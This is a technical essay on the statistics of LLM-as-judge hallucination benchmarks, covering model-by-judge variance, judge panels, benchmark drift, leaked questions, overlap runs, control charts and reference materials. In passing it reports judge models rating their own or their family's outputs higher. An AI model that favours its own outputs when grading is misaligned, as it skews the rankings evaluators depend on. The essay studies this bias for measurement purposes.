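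Favouritism is one possible cause of the interaction, but probably a small one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) attributes at most 4.8% of the interaction to judges preferring their own outputs. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), the three judge models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested preferred outputs from their own family.

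### The smallest detectable difference

Anand gives a formula for the error in comparing two models that face the same questions and judges:

V = s_mq²/q + s_mj²/j + s_mqj²/(q × j) + s_e²/(q × j × r)

Here q is the number of questions, j the number of judges and r the number of times each judge marks the same response. The first term is the interaction between model and question, which arises when, for example, one model is more accurate on law and another on medicine. The second is the interaction between model and judge. The third arises when a judge treats a model differently on particular questions, and the last is the judge's random error. A judge's general strictness and a question's general difficulty don't appear because they affect both models equally.

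The smallest detectable difference between two models is then:

1.96 × √(2V)

As the number of questions grows, every term except s_mj²/j shrinks towards zero. If the model-by-judge standard deviation, s_mj, is 2 points, the smallest difference an evaluator can detect with one judge is 1.96 × √(2 × 4), or about 5.5 points, however many questions they add. Using four judges reduces the variance from 4 to 1 and the smallest detectable difference to about 2.8 points.

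Even this is optimistic, because a true difference of exactly 5.5 points would pass the threshold only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 7.9 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Margins of error that cover only the choice of questions hide this limit. Anand found them 1.3 to 2.8 times too small. Adding data can make them more misleading. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) showed this using votes on pairs of chatbot answers. With 2,000 pairs, nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the intervals had narrowed around a biased result.

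Anand also expresses the limit as a ceiling on reliability, s_m²/(s_m² + s_mj²), where s_m is the standard deviation of the models' true scores. If s_m is 4 points and s_mj is 2, reliability with one judge is at most 0.8, the conventional minimum. If the models are closer together, with an s_m of 2 points, the ceiling falls to 0.5. A benchmark can therefore separate strong models from weak ones reliably and still fail to rank the top models reliably.

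### What the studies measured

Anand's study is the most direct measurement of the model-by-judge interaction. It tested 14 models with three prompt configurations each, counting every combination as a separate "system" for a total of 42. Nine judges scored each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three general chat benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a set Anand had selected to separate systems well, but none of these four sources is a factuality test.

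On MT-Bench, differences between systems made up only 4.5% of the variance in scores. With 30 questions and one judge, the smallest detectable difference was 0.63 points. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand found were smaller than this after conversion to the same scale. Some could still be real, because the 0.63-point limit comes from using Anand's own scoring instructions, and MT-Bench's native instructions are more precise.

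The reliability ceiling on MT-Bench depended considerably on the choice of judges. It was 0.60 with all nine judges, which included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with the six current ones. Prompts also affected the results. Differences between configurations of the same model accounted for 56% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench, so model rankings may largely reflect differences in prompts.

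Messing analysed two tests and got very different results. The first used 141 responses by four models, taken from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Three judges marked the responses as safe or unsafe. Overall differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, their disagreements over particular responses for 16.7%, and their different reactions to rewordings of the judging prompt for 12.4%. The analysis doesn't include the model-by-judge interaction, so we can't tell from these shares how often changing the judge would reverse a ranking.

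The second was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that needs no judge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance and prompts only 2.7%. Messing had excluded a prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of the responses were cut off. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. A small prompt share is therefore reassuring only if the evaluator's prompts and answer limits work properly.

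In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and judge one another's answers on MT-Bench and MindEval, a test of mental health support. When a single judge scored a model on MT-Bench, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance of the model's average score. This share is so high partly because averaging over 80 questions shrinks the variance from other sources. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges accounted for 26% of the variance of a single score but 97% of the variance of the average.

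Much of that variance would cancel in a comparison between models. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average scores Zhu and colleagues published for each model-judge pair imply a standard deviation of about 0.58 points for judges' general strictness and 0.57 for the model-by-judge interaction. The top three models' averages were within 0.14 points of one another, which is far too close for one judge to separate.

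*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies a related statistical method to questions and repeated attempts. It tests 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test; and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in several languages. It uses *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate variance components for yes-or-no results without treating them as continuous measurements.

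NIST's *New Report* separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second, because another set of questions might favour the other model. The report also splits variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. It compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%, and the models answered each question more consistently in the task about data tables than in the one about logical fallacies. This split doesn't include variation from judges.

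None of the four studies used a dedicated factuality test. MMLU and GPQA-Diamond test knowledge, but they give models a fixed list of options and little reason to abstain. The formula applies to any crossed test, but the variance shares depend on the task, models and judges, so the shares from these studies can't be assumed to hold for hallucination rates. The choice of judge will probably matter less when judges have short reference answers than it does in safety or chat tests.

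Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, provide some support for this. They combined ten judge models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 set-ups, which all marked the same 600 answers to expert-level questions. All 60 agreed on 429 answers. The judge model was the largest source of variation, while reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency. The average accuracy of 96.5% is probably slightly too high, because where at least 90% of the set-ups agreed, the study used their majority verdict as the correct one. All the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the study can't show whether judges treat answers from different models differently.

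### An estimate from factuality data

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate of the model-by-judge interaction for factuality. Three small open-weight models each answered the same 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. Seven judges marked the 900 answers, and a person labelled them for factual correctness. The human labels gave hallucination rates of 38.0% for Gemma, 44.7% for Llama and 51.0% for Mistral.

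The judges used several prompts. With one, they counted anything that the reference answer didn't support as a hallucination. With another, they counted only contradictions and false claims, so a model could add a true detail without penalty. The table uses the published results for the four commercial judges.

| Percentage points, four judges | Prompt that penalises unsupported additions | Prompt that penalises only false content |
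|---|---|---|
| Average bias against the human labels | +21.7 | −0.2 |
| General strictness, standard deviation between judges | 15.9 | 2.1 |
| Model-by-judge interaction, standard deviation | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Smallest detectable difference from this interaction, one judge | 14.9 | 6.9 |
| Same, four judges | 7.5 | 3.5 |

With the first prompt, a single judge couldn't reliably detect even the 13-point gap between Gemma and Mistral. GPT-5-mini measured it as 32 points and Claude Opus 4.7 as fewer than 10. The second prompt made the four judges much more consistent, but a single judge still couldn't reliably separate Llama from Gemma or Mistral.

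These are rough figures, based on three models and four judges. Each rate comes from only 300 answers, so sampling error contributes to both interaction estimates and could explain much of the 2.5 points. The result also depends on which judges are included. Adding the three small open-weight judges raises the interaction under the second prompt from 2.5 to about 5.7 points, largely because one of them missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers.

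A single judge can account for most of the interaction. In DeShong and colleagues' test of dental coaches, the published rates imply an interaction of about 4.8 points with all five judges, but less than 1 point without GPT-6.1 Sol.

### More questions, judges, prompts or runs

The next table compares remedies for a hypothetical hallucination test. It assumes standard deviations of 2 points for the model-by-judge interaction, 30 for the model-by-question interaction, and 15 each for the three-way interaction and random error. The last three are large because they describe single verdicts, which can only be 0% or 100%.

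| Design (invented) | Responses per model | Verdicts per model | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one judge | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.4 points |
| 4,000 questions, one judge | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5.8 points |
| 1,000 questions, one judge marks each response four times | 1,000 | 4,000 | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 questions, four judges mark every response | 1,000 | 4,000 | 3.9 points |
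| 1,000 questions, four judges take turns | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.2 points |

Rotating the judges is the most efficient option here. Each judge marks a quarter of the questions, so the evaluator needs no more verdicts than with a single judge. The same judge has to mark a given question for every model, or differences in strictness won't cancel. The evaluator also has to shuffle the questions first, so that one judge doesn't get all the law questions.

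Zhu and colleagues tested rotation on MT-Bench with five judge calls per question. A single judge disagreed with the full panel about which model ranked first 51% of the time. With rotation, this fell to 20%, compared with 27% when all five judges marked the same response. Because the experiment used the full panel's ranking as the standard, it shows that rotation can substitute for the panel with fewer judge calls, but it doesn't test whether the panel was right.

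Changing the judging instructions can be even cheaper. When Anand replaced a generic scoring prompt with MT-Bench's own template, scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two responses is better almost eliminated the interaction, though systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their response came first. Paired comparisons can't replace ordinary verdicts in a factuality test because they produce a ranking but no hallucination rate.

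Evaluators can add prompts for the model under test to the formula just as they add judges. If models respond differently to a prompt, the error from that interaction shrinks only with more prompts. On MMLU, Messing compared spending a fixed budget on questions alone with adding prompts once the questions ran out. Adding prompts roughly halved the error at larger budgets. Evaluators should average only over prompts with equivalent instructions, so they should not mix prompts that encourage guessing with ones that invite abstention.

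For the same number of verdicts, having a judge repeat its verdicts usually helps less than adding questions or judges. Yagubyan found that noise within the judge made up 44.7% of the variance in individual scores, but this noise largely averages out over a thousand questions. For every total number of verdicts Anand examined, the best design had each judge mark each response once. With 120 verdicts per system on MT-Bench, that meant 30 questions and four judges.

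Evaluators still need a few repeats to measure the noise, and they have to check that the judges produced a new response each time. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges at first returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeats. If Anand hadn't noticed this, the study would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

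More judges help less if they learned from similar data and make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to checking a summary against its source. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391 on the main dataset, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges like them could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.206 on another task, where ten judges would be equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

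Panels didn't clearly beat the best single judge in Kohli's tests, and on one dataset the panel was 6.5 points less accurate. But an evaluator needs human labels to identify the best judge. A panel can also improve comparisons between models without improving individual verdicts, because it averages out biases particular to each judge.

The smallest detectable difference doesn't account for errors that all the judges share. In the Finnish data, all four commercial judges overestimated all three models' rates under the stricter prompt. Averaging the judges' estimates gave a rate 21.7 points too high, and adding more judges with the same tendency would have made the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Changing the prompt removed almost all of this bias, but only comparison with the human labels could have revealed it.

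The formula also treats judges as random draws from a larger group, but judges, like evaluators, are rarely chosen at random. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, selected judges by how well they did on 320 test cases. Messing treats judges as a fixed list because evaluators choose them deliberately. This is more realistic for a leaderboard with a permanent panel, but the results then apply only to that panel. Treating judges as random seems better for comparing evaluators who choose different judges, provided the study names the group the judges represent.

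### A design for a factuality study

An interlaboratory study of hallucination rates could have three parts, all using the same 1,000 short factual questions, reference answers and scoring rule. It would report wrong answers both as a share of all questions and as a share of attempted questions.

| Part | What varies | What stays the same | Responses | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging | 6 judges, 3 wordings of one plain prompt | One organiser collects the responses | 18,000 | 144,000 |
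| Common method | 8 evaluators, 2 runs each | Prompt, and the same 6 judges in rotation | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| Usual methods | 8 evaluators, each with its own prompt and judge | Questions, reference answers and scoring rule | 48,000 | 48,000 |

Each part would test the same six open-weight models, two each with low, medium and high error rates. The judges should come from at least four developers. In the first part, every judge would mark every response, and mark a third of them twice, so the design crosses judges with models, questions and wordings. In the second, evaluators would query the models and run the judges themselves. They should submit their first results before seeing anyone else's, so that bugs like Singapore's parsing error remain in the data.

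The total of 288,000 verdicts is less than the 350,000 that Anand analysed, so the judging is feasible. Recruiting eight evaluators would be harder. They should include commercial testing firms and universities as well as government institutes.

Analysts would use the common-method part to estimate repeatability and reproducibility for each model, as in ISO 5725. The spread between evaluators should be larger in the usual-methods part, and the difference would show how much sharing a prompt and judges reduces disagreement. Analysts would use the judging part to estimate how much the effects of the judge and the prompt wording depend on the model being evaluated. The mixed models in AI 800-3 suit these yes-or-no verdicts, but analysts would have to add terms for judges and evaluators.

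With eight evaluators, the estimate of the general spread between them would be rough. For any one model, the 95% interval would run from about 0.7 to 2 times the estimated standard deviation. The estimate of the interaction between models and evaluators, which affects rankings, would be more precise because all six models contribute to it. Its interval would run from 0.8 to 1.3 times the estimate. Adding models is therefore a practical way to learn more about rankings when few evaluators are available.

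Experts would also need to label a random sample of responses from the judging part to find errors that all the judges share. With 200 responses per model, and experts disagreeing with the judges' majority verdict on 10% of them, the study could detect a shared bias of about 2 points in the overall rate. It could detect a bias in a single model's rate only if the bias were more than 4 points.

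## Drift in questions, answers, judges and models

An interlaboratory study holds its questions and judges fixed for a few weeks, but published hallucination rates accumulate over years, and readers compare new ones with old ones. Claude Fable 5's reported rate on AA-Omniscience rose from 55% in June 2026, according to an Artificial Analysis chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, to 63.6% in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The September rate for its successor, Fable 5.1, was 72.6%. About half of the nearly 18-point difference between Fable 5's June rate and Fable 5.1's September rate therefore had nothing to do with the new model.

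*Drift* is a change over time in a test's questions, reference answers, judge or tested model that alters the score. It can make an evaluator's results differ from its own earlier ones as much as two evaluators' results differ from each other. Artificial Analysis's version history and the paper by Jackson and colleagues show that AA-Omniscience has had two sets of questions and three judges in about a year.

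| Period | Questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2025 | 6,000 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview |
| First half of 2026 | 6,000 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
| From August 2026 | 6,000 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| From October 2026 (v1.1) | 3,000, some of them new | GPT-5.6 Luna |

### Questions that become too easy

Evaluators replace questions mainly because nearly every model comes to answer them correctly. Such questions are *saturated* and no longer help to tell models apart.

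Vectara's original leaderboard was close to this point in October 2025. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reported that AntGroup's Finix S1-32B ranked first with a hallucination rate of 0.6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked second with 0.7%. On a test of 1,000 articles, this gap was one summary.

Vectara then switched to 7,731 articles. About half are simple, such as a news story about panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. The lowest rate on the new set was 3.3%, more than five times the lowest on the old set. A gap of 0.1 percentage points now equals about eight summaries.

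The two lowest rates belong to different models, so they don't show how much the new articles raised any one model's rate. Vectara retested many models from the old leaderboard, so it should have both rates for each, but its announcement includes only the new ones. Even comparing both rates for every model wouldn't isolate the effect of the articles, because Vectara revised the prompt at the same time. The mix of articles also affects a model's rate, since models hallucinated more on complex articles and generally more on longer ones. For example, a model with rates of 5% on simple articles and 11% on complex ones would score about 8% on the present mix, but 6.5% if three quarters of the articles were simple.

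For AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published with v1, added new questions, and repaired ambiguous or faulty ones. The firm warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. It plots each model's net scores on v1 and v1.1 side by side. Most models scored lower on v1.1, which the firm attributes to the new dataset, not to any decline in the models.

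Removing saturated questions lowers the net score but hardly affects the hallucination rate, whose denominator excludes correct answers. Suppose a model answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly and 1,200 wrongly, and abstains on 1,200. If the evaluator drops 2,000 questions that the model got right, the model's net score falls from 40 to 10, while its hallucination rate stays at 50%.

Published figures for two models fit this reasoning, as far as they go.

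| Model | Measure | v1 | v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Accuracy | 67.2% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Net score | 43 | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Hallucination rate | 72.6% | About 69% |
| Command A+ | Hallucination rate | 14% | 14% |

The 69% is calculated from rounded figures and could be anything from 65% to 73%, so neither model's hallucination rate clearly changed. Net scores generally fell, but Fable 5.1's did not. Faulty questions may lower a knowledgeable model's score the most, so that repairing them helped Fable 5.1 more than other models, but two models are far too few to test this.

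New questions can also change a ranking. Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard ranked GPT-6 Astra first on v1 with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. On v1.1, Fable 5.1 is third, behind two newer models, and Astra is no longer in the top three.

### Reference answers that are wrong or out of date

Correcting reference answers changes the scores of unchanged models. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers, about 130, are faulty. These errors matter little for a model like o4-mini, which got most questions wrong, but a lot for GPT-5 Thinking with web search, which missed only 4.9%. If GPT-5 Thinking gave the true answer to all of the affected questions, correcting the references would cut its misses to 1.9%.

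In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a revised set that keeps 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions. They removed the other 3,326 (77%), some because they were redundant rather than wrong. They also rebalanced the topics and rewrote the judge's instructions. A model's score can differ between the two sets for any of these reasons, so anyone reporting a "SimpleQA" rate needs to state which set they used. To isolate the effect of corrected answers, an evaluator could score the same responses to the retained questions twice, once against the old reference answers and once against the new ones.

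Other answers are correct when written but later become outdated. Question writers usually prevent this by including a date in the question. Jackson and colleagues give the example "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which already has several answers and will gain more as courts decide new cases. Their revised version asks for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They also dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because it depended on one particular source. Its answer would also have become outdated with the next edit.

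Even a question with a permanent answer can become easier, because newer models are trained on more recent text. Jackson and colleagues estimated when the answer to each question first became public. Fewer than 2% of the answers became public in 2025, so a model trained only on text from before 2025 could lose at most about 2 points of accuracy. The effect will be larger for evaluators who keep adding recent questions.

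### New judges for the same questions

On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) made GPT-5.6 Luna the judge for AA-Omniscience, the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents, replacing the previous judges. The firm reported that most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point and that the largest increase was 2.7 points.

This is weak evidence about hallucination rates, because the index combined nine benchmarks and one minus the hallucination rate had a weight of 4%. The rate alone would have had to change by 25 points to move the index by one point.

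Fable 5's results show how much a small change in score can hide. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a net score of 40 for the model. That score and the 55% hallucination rate are enough to calculate its accuracy and its share of wrong answers.

| Claude Fable 5 on the v1 questions | June, old judge | September, new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | About 61% | 65.4% |
| Wrong | About 21% | About 22% |
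| Partial or not attempted | About 17% | About 13% |
| Net score | 40 | 43 |
| Hallucination rate | 55% | 63.6% |

The share of wrong answers barely changed, but more responses counted as correct and fewer as partial or not attempted. This shrank the denominator of the hallucination rate from about 39% of the questions to 35%, and the rate rose by nearly 9 points.

Accuracy had a weight of 8% in the index, so the 4-point gain added about 0.3 points. The higher hallucination rate subtracted about the same amount, so a reader who saw only the index would have noticed neither change.

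Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate also rose. It was 50% in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). After the change of judge, Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard listed the model with 61% accuracy and a net score of 37, which implies a hallucination rate of about 62%.

The new judge is the most likely cause, but the published figures don't prove it. Artificial Analysis doesn't state whether it regraded stored responses or collected new ones. If it collected new ones, the models or their settings could also have changed. Random variation is unlikely to explain the change. Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found standard deviations below 0.005 in the net score. They probably mean 0.5 points on the scale from −100 to 100, because changing one of the 6,000 answers moves the score by about 0.02 points. By ISO's rule, two runs should then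 differ by no more than 1.4 points 95% of the time, but Fable 5's net score rose by about 3 points.

Artificial Analysis chose the new judge because it agreed strongly with human graders. Jackson and colleagues had chosen the first judge for the same reason, after comparing it with three other models. Both choices can be sound and still produce different rates, because two judges that each match people on 95% of verdicts can disagree with each other on as many as 10%. A change in about 5% of verdicts would have been enough to produce Fable 5's new rate. The newer judge is a more capable model and probably more accurate, which would mean that the earlier rates for Fable 5 and Opus 5 were too low. The announcement gives no agreement figures that would show which judge is more accurate.

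Evaluators can't always keep an old judge. Artificial Analysis replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash because Google was retiring it. The firm lists the change under version 4.0 of its index, which ran from January to June 2026, but gives no exact date, so readers can't be sure which judge produced a score from early that year. For HealthBench, the firm still uses GPT-4.1. This keeps new results comparable with old ones, but the judge is outdated, and the firm can use it only as long as OpenAI offers it. An open-weight judge stays available because the evaluator can store a copy.

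### Models that change under one name

A hosted model can change without a new name, and one name sometimes covers more than one model. Anthropic's safety filters flag some requests to Fable 5, and a fallback can pass these to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions. The published hallucination rate for "Claude Fable 5" therefore combines results from two models.

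Evaluators handled flagged requests differently. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that the API refused these requests unless the evaluator turned on the fallback. Some evaluators wanted to measure Fable 5 alone, and others what a customer would get. If Artificial Analysis had counted the flagged questions as abstentions, and if those questions were typical of the rest, Fable 5's rate in June would have been about 44% instead of 55%.

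Anthropic could produce a change of similar size by adjusting the filter without changing the model. For Fable 5.1, the fallback can also go to Opus 5, so the mixture has already changed once between versions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's system card disclosed hidden throttling that made Fable 5 perform worse for users trying to build competing models, and that the company later backed away from it. Two evaluators could therefore have seen different behaviour depending on when they ran their tests and how the service classified their purpose.

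An evaluator who tests a model only once, at release, cannot detect later changes. The rate stays on the leaderboard but describes the service as it was in the week of the test.

### Leaked questions

Contamination occurs when models learn published test questions during training. It makes a test drift even if the evaluator changes nothing, and it affects some models more than others.

Artificial Analysis publishes part of AA-Omniscience and keeps the rest private. At the launch of v1.1, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the two parts. The two scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public score averaged 0.2 points lower.

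Leakage that helped every model equally would not affect the correlation, which would still be 0.991 if all 86 models had gained 10 points on the public questions. It would affect the average difference between public and private scores, which is close to zero. Together, the two figures show that the public questions are about as hard as the private ones and that most models had no large advantage on them.

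These results are weaker evidence about any single model. The correlation is high partly because the models range from very weak to very strong. If their scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, then even with a correlation of 0.991, a typical model's public score would differ by about 3 points from the one predicted by its private score, so a 3-point gain from leaked questions would not stand out.

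Timing also limits the check. The new public questions probably appeared with v1.1, so developers had little or no chance to train these 86 models on them. The result is therefore best treated as a baseline. If Artificial Analysis repeats the comparison in a year and newer models do clearly better on the public part, leakage will be the likely reason.

Comparing scores on the public and private questions also can't detect a leak that affects both sets. Each test of a hosted model sends the private questions to servers run by the developer or another company. If a developer trained on logs of these tests, public and private scores would rise together. There is no evidence that any developer has done so with this test.

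### Version numbers and overlap runs

Testing laboratories also have to replace instruments, chemicals and methods. They can't prevent every change, so they record each one and measure its effect.

The simplest remedy is a version number. Artificial Analysis renamed its test v1.1 when the questions changed, but it had already used three judges under the name "AA-Omniscience". The change in August appeared only in the version number of the overall index. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka uses the firm's scores in his gallery of models and stores the date he collected them, because the firm revises both its benchmarks and its results. A hallucination rate should be published with the test version, the judge, the model version and the date.

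Readers can see from a version number that two rates may not be comparable, but not how to adjust them. To work out the adjustment, an evaluator needs an *overlap run*, in which the same models take both the old test and the new one. The following figures are invented.

| Model | Old test | New test | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 27% | +7 |
| B | 30% | 35% | +5 |
| C | 40% | 46% | +6 |
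| D | 50% | 56% | +6 |

The new test gives rates 6 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Suppose model E had a rate of 35% on the old test before its developer withdrew it, and a new model, F, has 36% on the new test. E would probably have had about 41% on the new test, so F is about 5 points better, although the raw rates make it look slightly worse.

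The adjustment has its own uncertainty. With n models in the overlap run and a standard deviation of s between the differences, the 95% interval for one more model is:

mean difference ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

For four models, t is 3.18, taken from a standard statistical table. The interval is 6 ± 2.9 points, so E's rate on the new test would be between about 38% and 44%. F is still better, ignoring the sampling error in F's own rate.

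If the four differences had been +12, 0, +6 and +6, the average would still be 6 points, but the interval would be 6 ± 17 points, too wide to be useful for converting a rate. The change would have affected models unequally, much like an interaction between model and judge. In that case, the evaluator should start a new series and not try to connect it with the old one.

The figures from August's change of judge serve as an accidental overlap run with two models. Fable 5's hallucination rate rose by about 9 points and Opus 5's by about 12. Both models come from Anthropic, and the shift seems to depend on how many responses the old judge had marked as partial or not attempted, so applying a 10-point correction to another company's model would be a guess. A proper overlap run needs models from several developers, with hallucination rates ranging from low to high.

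Changing one thing at a time also makes it possible to examine each effect separately. Artificial Analysis did this when it replaced the judge in August and the questions in October, whereas Vectara changed its articles and its prompt together.

Overlap runs take the least work when only the judge changes. The evaluator can give stored responses to both judges without rerunning the tested models, so even withdrawn models can be included. Artificial Analysis has regraded all models after repairs to the grading of other benchmarks, including one in November 2026. Regrading keeps a leaderboard consistent but doesn't correct figures already published elsewhere. The Decoder's article, for example, still gives Fable 5 a rate of 55%.

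### Control charts

Overlap runs work for planned changes. To catch unannounced ones, laboratories measure the same check sample at regular intervals and plot the results on a *control chart*. The chart has a line at the average of the early results, warning limits two standard deviations on either side of it, and action limits at three.

Suppose an evaluator has a model answer the same 500 questions every week. If 6.6% of verdicts change between two runs, as they did for Qwen-3 8B in one of the repeated-answer tests, the weekly rate has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. If the rate averages 25%, the warning limits are 23.4% and 26.6%, and the action limits are 22.6% and 27.4%. A result of 27.9% would call for an investigation, because ordinary variation exceeds the action limits only about once in 370 weeks.

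A chart can also reveal slow drift. Eight weekly results in a row on the same side of the average would be suspicious even if all were within the limits, since the chance of this without drift is below 1% in any given eight weeks.

Evaluators would need three check samples to find out which part of a test has changed.

| Weekly check | What could cause a change |
|---|---|
| The judge marks a fixed set of stored responses | The judge |
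| A stored open-weight model answers fixed questions | The judge, the software or the settings |
| A hosted model answers the same questions | Any of these, or the hosted model |

If the hosted model's rate moves while the other two charts stay level, the model or the service around it has probably changed. The stored responses must include partial answers and abstentions as well as clear errors, or the chart could miss a shift like the one in August.

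A simple check of this kind would also catch mistakes. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but the model's accuracy and net score in the original paper imply a rate of about 49%. By April, the lowest rate on the leaderboard kept by Jackson and colleagues was 17%, so the 0% figure was no longer listed. Missing data or a display error seems the most likely explanation, and a limit set from earlier results would have flagged the figure before publication.

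A level chart shows that a test is stable, but the test may still be inaccurate. Sending the same questions to a developer's servers every week also gives the developer more chances to collect them, so evaluators should use different questions for these checks than for their published rates.

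## What reference materials for factuality tests would require

Laboratories check whether their results are correct, not just consistent, by measuring a *reference material*, a stable sample with a value that its producer has established. If a laboratory measures 5.4 and the certified value is 5.0 ± 0.1, it has probably found a bias in its measurements, without needing results from other laboratories. Factuality tests have no accepted equivalent yet, although several datasets and programmes meet some of the requirements.

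### From frozen serum to a laboratory's result

The entry *certified reference material* in JCGM's international vocabulary of measurement says that a certified material comes with documents from an authoritative body giving at least one property value, its uncertainty and its traceability. ISO 17034 sets the requirements for producers, and ISO's *Reference materials* (2024) explains how to assess a material and assign its values.

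Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues (2020), in *Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments*, list what NIST has to establish before it certifies a value:

- exactly which property the value describes
- homogeneity, meaning that every portion above a minimum size has the same value
- stability over a stated period, if the user stores the material properly
- accuracy within a stated uncertainty
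- traceability, a documented chain of calibrations leading to a higher reference such as the SI units
- documentation that lets users decide whether the value suits their purpose

NIST publishes no value if it has doubts about the property, homogeneity or stability, but it can still publish a non-certified value if only the accuracy, traceability or documentation is inadequate.

One NIST reference material, SRM 968, is frozen human serum with known amounts of fat-soluble vitamins. NIST typically starts a project by defining who needs a material and why. Staff then spend a year or two obtaining and processing the material and developing methods, and up to three more years on measurements, statistics and documents.

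Homogeneity depends on how much of the material a laboratory uses. Beauchamp and colleagues give the example of a sediment in which chromium is distributed evenly enough for tests on 500 milligrams but perhaps not on 5. NIST also has to consider whether a material stays stable during shipping and years of storage. It sent several issues of the serum to laboratories as unknown samples over about two decades. It tracked the consensus results for β-carotene because earlier studies had shown that it was a reasonable stand-in for the other vitamin-related compounds.

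A result that deviates from the certified value may come from a faulty measurement rather than a change in the material. NIST measured another material, powdered oyster tissue, repeatedly over 19 years, and four results for aluminium and one for cobalt disagreed with the certificate. These results followed no pattern over time, so measurement errors were the more likely cause.

Most certificates have an expiry date, which NIST can extend if the evidence supports it. If a certified value comes into doubt before then, NIST stops selling the material until new measurements resolve the doubt.

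Suppose the certificate gives 0.20 ± 0.01 micrograms of β-carotene per millilitre (an invented figure), and a hospital laboratory measures 0.24. The laboratory should look for a bias before it tests more patients. In practice it would often use a cheaper material whose producer calibrated its method against NIST's serum, which adds a link to the traceability chain.

The check works only if the serum is *commutable*, meaning that it behaves in the measuring procedure as patients' samples do. If freezing changed the serum in a way that affected one method but not another, the two methods could disagree on the serum yet agree on every patient's sample. Beauchamp and colleagues stress that commutability depends on both the material and the procedure, so no producer can guarantee it for a procedure that doesn't exist yet. NIST designs its materials for reference methods that are fairly insensitive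 to what else is in the sample, and leaves developers of routine methods to check whether the materials are commutable with their methods.

A label such as "false" is a category rather than an amount, and ISO's *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024) covers reference materials for properties of this kind, such as plant species and DNA sequence. Producers can establish the category from documents about the material's origin, from measurements or from expert judgement, and they state their confidence in it instead of a margin of error. NIST certifies a material's identity only at its highest level of confidence, when every ambiguity has been resolved. If experts can explain an ambiguity but not remove it, NIST can publish the identity without certifying it.

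### Candidates for factuality tests

Each of the candidates in this table would check a different part of a test.

| Requirement | Stored responses with expert labels | Questions with sourced, dated answers | Open-weight model with frozen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Whether each response is correct under a written rule | The correct answer on a given date | The model's error rate on named questions, with a stated denominator |
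| Homogeneity | Copies are identical, but small subsets differ in difficulty | Copies are identical, but small subsets differ in difficulty | Copies are identical, but runs can differ |
| Stability | The text stays the same, but judges may learn the labels | Facts change, and models may learn the answers | The weights stay the same, but chips and software change |
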